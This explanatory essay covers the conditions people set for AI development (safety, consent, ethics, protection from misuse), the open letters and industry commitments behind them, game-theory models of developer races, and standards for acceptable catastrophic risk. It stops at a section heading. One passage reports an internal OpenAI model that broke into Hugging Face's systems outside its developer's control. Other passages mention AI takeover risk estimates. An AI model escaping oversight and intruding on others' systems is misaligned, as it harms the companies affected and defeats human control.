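# Conditions for safe, voluntary and ethical AI development, and why each is hard to guarantee

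## The four conditions and who sets them

People who accept the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually do so on four conditions: that it is safe, that they have a say in it, that its builders act ethically, and that they are protected from anyone who would use it to do harm. The first two appear in the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in".

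The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar, "most cognitive tasks". The difference would matter a lot if the ban became law, since a system might pass the lower bar years before the higher one.

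The signatories have little else in common. The Associated Press covered the launch under the headline *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), which brings together a British prince, a right-wing American broadcaster and a co-founder of Apple. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on AI, also signed. So did Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and several evangelical leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Reported signature totals differ. The statement's own page gives 71,390, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō gathered for the same petition, while a list of open letters on the Future of Life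 Institute's site gives 134,015.

Other documents name overlapping conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for systems that stay safe throughout their working lives, widely shared benefits, cooperation against "corner-cutting on safety standards", and builders who accept some responsibility for misuse. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* reports that sixteen companies made promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to measure the risks of their most capable models, including misuse, and in extreme cases not to build or release a model whose risks they could not contain. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, a letter asking the US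 government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary.

None of these groups has the authority to impose its conditions on anyone else. The Seoul companies made promises about their own conduct. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" work inside the industry and make up a small part of it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduced a tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The seniority of some signers partly makes up for their small numbers. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also backed it, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort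 to manage risks of advanced AI*. Outside the industry, an actors' union, a teachers' union and the Congress of Christian Leaders support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI.

Such people don't share a philosophy, but for some purposes they don't need to. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed a term from constitutional law, "incompletely theorized agreement", for when people agree on a practical measure without settling their deeper disagreement, because the problem is urgent and the disagreement won't be resolved soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent.

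Vague wording causes problems when somebody has to apply it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that "emerging risks", a phrase in the letter "Pacing the Frontier", lets the public think of today's security failures while some signers have in mind machines that displace humanity. thezvi, who supports the letter, conceded that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought that was the right choice. "Safe" and "buy-in" are just as open to interpretation, so each condition needs a definition before anyone can ask whether a developer has met it.

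### Some technical terms

A modern AI *model* is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts an enormous number of learned parameters, or *weights*, until the program performs well on example data. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and a *developer* is the company or state body that trains it. The Seoul companies define frontier models in much the same way in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; AGORA's archive copy). Because the frontier moves, a model covered by the promises in 2024 can fall outside them two years later without having become any less dangerous.

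Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run and alter it, a practice called *open weights*. A developer can't undo this once people have made copies. The practice is contentious, and Willison (2026) quotes a statement from the summer's argument about it: "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, often over many steps. Alexandr Wang, then at the data company Scale AI, told a US congressional committee that agents "go beyond conversations and recommendations" to actively assist people. He expected them in every industry (Wang, 2025).

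*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. The Asilomar researchers chose a different target, "human values", which can differ from what developers and users intend. For example, a system that helps a swindler pursues what its user intends, but little that anyone else would value.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems developing more capable successors with little or no human involvement. In 2017 the Asilomar researchers wanted "strict safety and control measures" for any system designed to do this. In July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" said that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Wang, who had since become Meta's chief AI officer, later warned that upcoming models could improve themselves beyond human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief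 Warns 'Superintelligence Is Arriving'*.

### Four conditions, and a case that breaks each

*Safety* means that the chance and size of unintended harm from an AI system are below a level that somebody has justified as acceptable. *Voluntariness* means that the people who bear the risks and changes of AI have agreed to them and could have refused without undue hardship. *Ethical conduct* is what a developer owes to people, and perhaps to AI systems, beyond preventing accidents and misuse. The fourth condition is *protection against misuse*, which is harm that someone causes on purpose with the help of an AI system.

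An office assistant could be so dependable that within two years it does most of a country's clerical work, without ever leaking a file or inventing a figure. The clerks would lose their jobs without anyone having consulted them or their neighbours, and none of them could opt out of the resulting economy. The system would be safe, but nobody would have agreed to it. If "harm" included the lost jobs, safety would cover every other condition and stop being a useful term. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, complains about this lack of consent in Hardin's press release: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

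Suppose a health app recommends drug doses, and one in ten thousand of its answers recommends a lethal dose. Its users love it, and they chose it freely, knowing it was experimental and that they could have gone to a doctor instead. Consent can affect how much risk is acceptable, as it does for mountaineers, but it doesn't make the app's errors less frequent, and few people would call that error rate acceptable for medical advice.

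Suppose instead that the app works perfectly and harms no patients, but its developer trained it with the help of contract workers who sorted photographs of injuries for twelve hours a day and lost their pay if they complained. The developer wronged those workers, and no test of the finished app would reveal it. The workers' consent was also weak, so the conditions overlap here. Data work for AI is a large business. Wang told Congress that Scale's marketplace for it paid out nearly $500 million worldwide in 2024, but that total doesn't show how any individual worker fared.

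Whether a developer can also wrong an AI system is an open question. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) includes the interests of artificial minds among the things that competition could endanger, because countries that protected "digital workers" from mistreatment might lose business to countries that did not.

In the last and plainest case, a man asks a chatbot for a polite letter, in the style of a bank, asking customers to confirm their account details. The chatbot, working correctly, writes a good one, and the man empties the accounts of those who reply.

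Accidents and misuse need different remedies, though people who write about AI safety often put them under one heading. The Seoul companies, for instance, promised to consider the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse" together. Fixing a system's faults doesn't stop a criminal from using it, and a more capable and obedient system is more useful to him. Which condition has failed depends on intention, even when the damage looks the same. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This counts as a failure of safety because the model got out of OpenAI's control and no criminal directed it. It would count as misuse if one had.

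### Two meanings of "voluntary"

Campaigners who ask for public buy-in want the people affected by AI to have agreed to it, whereas companies that call their safety commitments voluntary mean that they chose to make them without a law requiring it. A company's commitments can therefore be voluntary in this sense even if it ignores the public.

In AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments, the companies undertake a set of "voluntary commitments", and paragraph VIII requires them to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company that answered "the public takes no part" would still comply with that paragraph. Governments and other "trusted actors" may give input on where the limits should lie, but none of the eight paragraphs commits a company to obtaining anyone's consent. More organisations had voluntarily joined by February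 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The reverse is just as possible. If voters elected a parliament on a promise of compulsory safety tests, developers would have no choice about the tests, but the public would have agreed to them. So someone who wants to end voluntary commitments may well be asking for more public consent.

Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and said governments would obviously have to regulate as well. In October 2026, he and Hinton were among about 400 scientists who argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards for AI systems* (2026). Their letter came a month after six companies signed a White House safety accord that had no formal means of enforcement.

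Some people inside the companies also want the decision made outside them. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier" that thezvi collected, agreed that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI progress. He added that the public can't decide this without knowing what the companies are training and using internally.

### Guarantees and good records

A guarantee of any of the four conditions means grounds for confidence that the condition will hold even when someone would benefit from breaking it. A good record shows only that the condition has held so far. For example, a developer may have delayed three releases to finish its safety tests, each time with no rival close behind. Those delays are real evidence about the developer's habits, but poor evidence about what it will do with the fourth release, when a rival is a week ahead and investors are impatient.

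Penalties can supply some of the missing grounds if they are large and likely enough. Suppose skipping a test would earn a company $100 million, the fine is $500 million, and inspectors catch one offender in ten. The expected fine is then $50 million, so cheating is profitable. If inspectors catch one in four, the expected fine rises to $125 million, which should deter a company that makes this calculation. Other grounds, such as giving an outsider the power to stop a release, don't depend on the calculation.

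In the Seoul promises, companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But the companies set those thresholds themselves, and they can let their approach "evolve" if they publish their reasons. A company could arguably loosen a limit as soon as it became inconvenient and still comply with the text.

An AI system's good record also doesn't guarantee that it will behave well later. A Google DeepMind employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" under the name Xerxes accepted that testers can check how an AI behaves now, but wrote that they can't yet find out whether its good behavior will last "when it matters". Aguirre wants to provide that guarantee through design, and argues in Keep The Future Human for AI tools under "meaningful and guaranteed human control".

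The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence ask for scientific consensus on safety, not proof. Engineers and doctors routinely reach consensus about things that carry some risk. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected to the statement because he read it as forbidding development "until proven safe", and he couldn't see how existing research would continue under such a rule. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for an acceptable level of risk.

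Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the statement's vagueness by pointing out that campaigners against child labour didn't first have to define "child" or "labour". Ball answered, surely rightly, that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. By July 2026 Ball had joined OpenAI, and that month he signed "Pacing the Frontier", arguing that having no plan for slowing down would be negligent.

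All four conditions are at least partly matters of degree. Risk is a quantity, so whether AI development is "safe" has a yes-or-no answer only once somebody has set the limit. Agreement varies with how many people gave it, how much they knew and what they would have lost by refusing. Any amount of forced labour breaches an ethical duty, but the duty to spread the benefits of AI to "as many people as possible", as the Asilomar researchers wanted, can be met to a greater or lesser extent. Protection against misuse is always partial, and one can measure how much help AI gives a criminal beyond what he could have found elsewhere.

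A reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both of the statement's tests. Probably none has met them completely. The tests are easier to meet if partial consensus and buy-in count, but then somebody has to decide how much of each is enough, and the signatories don't say who.

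## How competition rewards cutting corners

A developer can want to meet all four conditions and still have a reason to neglect them, because care takes time and money that a less careful rival spends on getting ahead. *Competitive pressure* is the loss of money, position or security that a developer expects if it is more careful than its rivals. Most of the theory about it concerns safety, but the same pressure applies to a company that takes time to consult the public, pays its data workers better or turns away suspicious customers.

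Researchers have built mathematical models of races between AI developers since at least 2013. Many of these models concern a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Nobody can test the models against a finished race, so they are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to carelessness.

### A race between two developers

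Suppose two developers are competing for a prize worth 100. Each decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to do its safety work or skip it. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips the work, it wins 75% of the time. The winner's system causes a catastrophe 2% of the time if the winner did its safety work and 20% of the time if it didn't. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and the loser always gets nothing.

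A developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance that no catastrophe follows, times 100. If both developers are careful, each gets 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49. If only A is careless, A gets 0.75 × 0.80 × 100 = 60 and B gets 0.25 × 0.98 × 100 = 24.5. If both are careless, each gets 0.5 × 0.80 × 100 = 40.

| Choices | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
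| Both careful | 49 | 49 | 2% |
| A careless, B careful | 60 | 24.5 | 15.5% |
| Both careless | 40 | 40 | 20% |

A wins 75% of races and causes a catastrophe in 20% of those, or 15% of all races. B wins the other 25% and causes a catastrophe in 2% of those, which adds 0.5%, for a total of 15.5%.

If B is careful, A gets 49 by being careful or 60 by being careless. If B is careless, A gets 24.5 by being careful or 40 by being careless. A does better by being careless in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip their safety work and end up with 40 each, when they could have had 49 each with a tenth of the risk.

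Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither talked than if both did. Neither developer is malicious or wrong about the danger. A gains 11 by being careless when B is careful, because the better chance of winning outweighs the greater risk of a ruined prize. A's calculation leaves out B's loss of 24.5 and any harm to the public.

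The outcome depends on the numbers. If skipping safety work raised the chance of winning to only 60%, a careless developer would get 48 against a careful rival, slightly less than the 49 it would get by also being careful.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for any number of teams and any level of care. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, as in the game above, where the loser gets nothing.

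The researchers then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are *n* teams and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*.

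Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, so that talent can count for twice as much as dropping every precaution, and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
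| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. More surprisingly, knowing how capable the teams are also makes it more dangerous, at least with two teams. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to take them as well. Halving the enmity between teams cuts the risk for five teams without this knowledge from 60% to 20%.

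Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and talent matters enough, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. When enmity is low and talent matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that more competitors mean more danger. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the industry splits into more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

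The study found that above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the two-developer game, suppose a catastrophe also reduces each developer's payoff by 300, in addition to the lost prize and regardless of who caused it. A careless race is then worth 40 − 0.20 × 300 = −20 to each developer. If its rival races carelessly, a developer can expect −60 from dropping out and −22 from racing carefully, so it races carelessly too.

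The study's abstract reports that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but that the effect on risk reverses at the same cutoff. Below the cutoff, when there are few firms, better-funded firms can afford more safety work. Large companies would profit if governments limited the number of firms, and critics of government intervention have warned that such a policy could mainly protect incumbents, so the finding doesn't by itself justify one. Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies that ask for regulation may want it because rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to match careless rivals.

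### Short races, long races and needless rules

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when regulation would improve matters. In their model, a race takes *W* rounds of work. Each round brings a small benefit, and finishing first brings a very large prize. A safe developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a faster speed *s*, but it may lose all its winnings in a setback, and inspectors may catch it and wipe out its earnings for the round. As in models of biological evolution, developers tend to copy others who are doing well rather than calculate the best strategy. The researchers worked out which behaviour spreads through a population of 100.

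In a short race, the big prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers share it 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones (*s* = 1.5), but they lose it if they suffer a setback, which has probability *p*. They therefore do better than two safe developers if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means *p* is below 33%. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, and the safe one gets nothing. If safe and unsafe opponents are equally common, safe behaviour spreads only if *p* is above 78%.

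When unsafe development has between a 33% and 78% chance of ending in disaster, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, yet unsafe behaviour takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and they think it is the only one where regulation helps in a short race. Above 78%, developers are careful anyway. Below 33%, the racers as a group do better by taking risks, so forcing them to be safe would lower welfare. With more than two racers, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where developers are voluntarily careful disappears, because a larger field is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

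In a long race, steady earnings matter more than the distant prize, so safe strategies become dominant. The researchers found that these strategies can become too common, and that under some conditions society would benefit from encouraging more risk-taking.

These warnings about regulation depend on a narrow definition of welfare as the developers' average payoff. A setback in the model means that developers lose their winnings. The researchers got similar results when setbacks hit every participant in the race, but they still didn't count harm to people outside it. Faster progress may justify a 30% chance that a company loses its investment, but the model doesn't show that it justifies a 30% chance of a disaster for the public.

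A regulator would also have to know which zone a race is in, and the risks of a new technology are hardest to estimate early on. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme that avoids this problem. Developers choose whether to pledge to be safe, and only those who break their pledge are punished, whereas the Seoul promises carry no sanction. A reckless developer can refuse to pledge, but in the model the others then stop taking precautions when racing against it, so it loses the advantage of having safe opponents.

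### Customers and reputations

None of these models accounts for the fact that customers usually prefer products that work, which matters in most industries. Suppose buyers would pay 30% more for a system from a careful developer, so that a careful winner's prize is 130. Two careful developers then get 63.7 each, while a careless developer facing a careful rival still gets only 60. But against a careless rival, a developer gets about 32 by being careful and 40 by being careless. The premium would have to exceed 63% for being careful to be the better choice whatever the rival did.

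*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, explains why such a premium may be hard to earn. Markets reward safety when customers can tell which products are safe, but buyers can't inspect a complex AI system, just as airline passengers can't inspect aviation software. Unsafe products can also harm people who didn't buy them. The paper's example is Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. A company that doesn't pay for harm to outsiders will spend too little on preventing it.

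Customers notice when a chatbot keeps inventing figures, so its maker has good reason to fix it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest substantially in preventing many kinds of accident but to neglect rare catastrophes. Buyers can't tell a 2% chance from a 20% chance of something that has never happened. Concern for reputation is also a weak safeguard against catastrophes, because a company's reputation suffers only after it fails, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no market in which to punish it.

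Speed may also be less of an advantage than it is in the models. Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some scholars think late entrants often do better. AI development may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finishing line. Companies that are close together would still have reason to rush, but a leader far ahead would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

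Finally, companies are made up of people, and many of them care what their products do. Askell and colleagues assume that developers want only profit in order to study something like the worst case. They don't find this assumption plausible, and they worry it could become self-fulfilling if people in the industry believed it of one another.

### When developers fear the catastrophe

In the basic game, a developer loses only the prize in a catastrophe. Real executives would have more to lose, including their lives. If each developer also loses an amount *K*, whoever caused the catastrophe, each payoff falls by *K* times the chance of catastrophe. When the rival is careful, a developer's payoff is 49 − 0.02*K* for being careful and 60 − 0.155*K* for being careless, so care is better once *K* exceeds about 81. When the rival is careless, the payoffs are 24.5 − 0.155*K* and 40 − 0.20*K*, so care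 is better only once *K* exceeds about 344.

Between those values, each developer would be careful if it were sure the other would be, and careless if it expected carelessness. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. If *K* is 100, being careful has the higher expected payoff only if a developer is at least 81% confident that its rival will be careful. If *K* is 200, the threshold falls to 29%.

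*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about the choice of whether to build superintelligence. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If winning is worth *W*, a takeover by the AI is a loss of *D*, and the chance of that takeover is *q*, a side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks a takeover would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates a mutual pause could be stable.

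A reader replied that the threshold would be higher for a leader who expects to die of old age unless superintelligence arrives soon, or who thinks there is a vast future to win. This is a good point because the threshold depends on how much particular people value winning, which outsiders can only guess.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that a catastrophe that strikes everyone cancels out when each side compares its options, so each acts on its fear of coming second. This is nearly right for a developer surrounded by careless rivals. In the two-developer game, being careful when the rival is careless lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 20% to 15.5%, and with ten careless rivals it would hardly change the chance. But when the rival is careful, being careless raises the chance from 2% to 15.5%, so the risk of catastrophe still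 affects the comparison.

Governments face a similar choice. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x* of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a stag hunt when it is smaller. For example, if the slower country has a one-in-four chance of being first and *A* is 100 more than *B*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 25 and a stag hunt when it is above 25.

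Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, which they admit is unrealistic. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing defeats itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it invites war and loss of control. They conclude that the contest depends on trust, and that states that want to survive have a reason to cooperate. In 2024, however, a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reported this recommendation but doubted that a race to AGI had begun.

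Statements by industry leaders suggest a stag hunt, but that is only mildly reassuring. In a stag hunt, both sides can still end up careless if each expects the other to be. A single participant who doesn't fear a catastrophe can also prevent the safe outcome. If B thinks a catastrophe is impossible, B will be careless, and A's best reply is to be careless too unless A's *K* is above 344.

### What makes mutual care possible

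Askell and colleagues identify five factors that help companies cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to something in the two-developer game:

| Factor | Meaning | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the others to be careful | The confidence needed: 81% or 29% in the examples above |
| Shared upside | Mutual care pays well | 49 each |
| Low exposure | A careful developer loses little if others cheat | It gets 24.5, when carelessness would have brought 40 |
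| Low advantage | A cheat gains little from others' care | It gets 60, when care would have brought 49 |
| Shared downside | Mutual carelessness is bad for all | 40 each, less any extra loss from a catastrophe |

Trust alone wouldn't prevent cheating in the original game, since a developer certain that its rival would be careful would still gain 11 by cheating. Trust becomes decisive once the other factors have turned the game into a stag hunt. Companies could work on several factors at once by sharing safety research, opening their work to oversight and correcting false beliefs about rivals. Fines, or agreements to share the winner's profits like the one in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), would change the payoffs directly. According to UChicago News' account of the Chicago study, a company that can credibly commit to going slowly may also persuade others to slow down.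 This is one form of the hoped-for "race to the top".

Developers can also watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady pace *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits, and the danger grows as the gap widens. "Racing" means going at full speed, and "pacing" means advancing together no faster than safety research does.

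Whether permanent pacing or permanent racing is stable depends on the disaster rate, averaged in a suitable way over the race. In the model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Firms that pace together give up growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), and permanent pacing can't last if the disaster rate is below that. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps taking business from it. Permanent racing can't last if the disaster rate is above this second figure. Between the two cutoffs, both patterns are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and in an example with a disaster rate of 0.9, the leading firm does about 1.5% worse by slowing down temporarily against a rival that won't. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

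A "low" disaster rate here means low compared with profits. The firms in the model lose only their future income in a disaster, however many people it kills. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of the wider losses into account.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm whose internal progress stays hidden for some time can race and build a lead before its rival reacts. At moderate disaster rates, with a cap on how high the risk can climb, pacing then survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an *embedded evaluator*, an independent expert who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, could shorten the delay. Their earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which assumes that a firm that stops can't start again, found that when disaster risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop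 if and only if its rival does. When firms can't observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, in which knowledge of rivals increases the danger. But teams in that model set their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's cheating by racing, and that threat deters cheating. Frontier developers revise their plans as rivals release new systems, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide on this point.

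The threat to race in return is a weaker deterrent when AGI is likely to arrive soon. Abraham and colleagues extended their model to many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive and end the game. Suppose again that accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by 25, and that an accelerated AGI lowers each country's payoff by 5. Suppose also that in every round without AGI, two careful countries each earn 1 more than two accelerating ones would, while a lone cheat earns 2 more. If AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in each round, the threat of permanent racing easily keeps both countries careful. If the chance is 50%, a country does better by cheating, because the game may end before the other can retaliate. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about this period: "late-stage AGI development becoming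 a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

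## What "safe" means and why it is hard to show

In the two-developer game, a careful developer's system caused a catastrophe 2% of the time and a careless developer's system 20% of the time. Real developers don't know how likely their own systems are to cause a catastrophe. They also don't agree on how low that probability should be, so a company in a hurry can pick whichever standard its system already meets.

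### Four standards

Under the simplest standard, a system is safe if the chance of a particular harm over a particular period is below a set numerical limit. An inspector can enforce this limit if someone can measure the chance.

Doctors use a different standard for drugs, whose benefits must outweigh their risks. A drug that kills one patient in a hundred may be worth taking for an aggressive cancer, but not for a headache. The patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit, which is much less true of AI. If a model earns its developer billions and slightly raises the chance of a worldwide disaster, most of the people exposed to that risk will get little of the money.

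"Safe" could instead mean no worse than what the system replaces. A self-driving car would pass if it killed fewer people per mile than human drivers do. This is often the fairest way to judge a product that does an existing job, but nothing today does what a superintelligence would do. The standard also works badly when developers are racing each other. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a developer can argue that its own equally dangerous model adds little risk, and the next developer can argue the same.

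The Statement on Superintelligence asks for broad scientific consensus, so the public doesn't have to judge technical evidence. But experts can agree on the basis of very little evidence. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives the example of the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it wouldn't, and the three who studied the question agreed, but their report ended by calling for more work because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". The test still went ahead. Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In the accompanying report, OpenAI judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and called for further research.

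### How much risk is acceptable

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But nobody can demand zero risk, since even crossing a street carries some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. The limit on acceptable risk must therefore lie somewhere between zero and 1%.

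Even if a new model had only a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to conclusions that decision theorists still argue about. Counting 10<sup>16</sup> potential future people, a figure he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would raise the total to 10 billion. Häggström now thinks that arguing about people who don't yet exist is an unnecessary detour when those alive today are at risk.

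The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction a person would accept to let AI development continue. He put his own at 2%, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might help with them. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected 160 million deaths.

Regulators in the United States and Europe expect the maker of a large passenger aircraft to show that any failure capable of destroying the plane will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a plane that flies for 60,000 hours would have a 0.006% chance of suffering a given failure of this kind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25% in a 2023 interview that Häggström cites. Even the lower figure is more than 1,600 times the aircraft's risk, and an AI catastrophe could kill far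 more people than a plane crash.

The aviation limit covers one type of failure in one plane, and engineers can check it against decades of flights and component tests. Amodei's estimate, by contrast, is a personal judgement about the whole future of a technology, with no comparable data behind it. The lack of data is itself a reason for concern, because aircraft makers must produce evidence before their planes carry passengers. Häggström, who also puts the current risk in double digits, thinks AI developers should likewise have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

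He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below one half at the 35th release. The leading companies could together reach that number quickly. The risks of similar models are probably not independent, since surviving one release is some evidence about the next, but we can still infer little about the total risk from a limit per model. Whatever the limit is, somebody still has to ask the people exposed to the remaining risk whether they accept it.

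### Why testing can't settle the question

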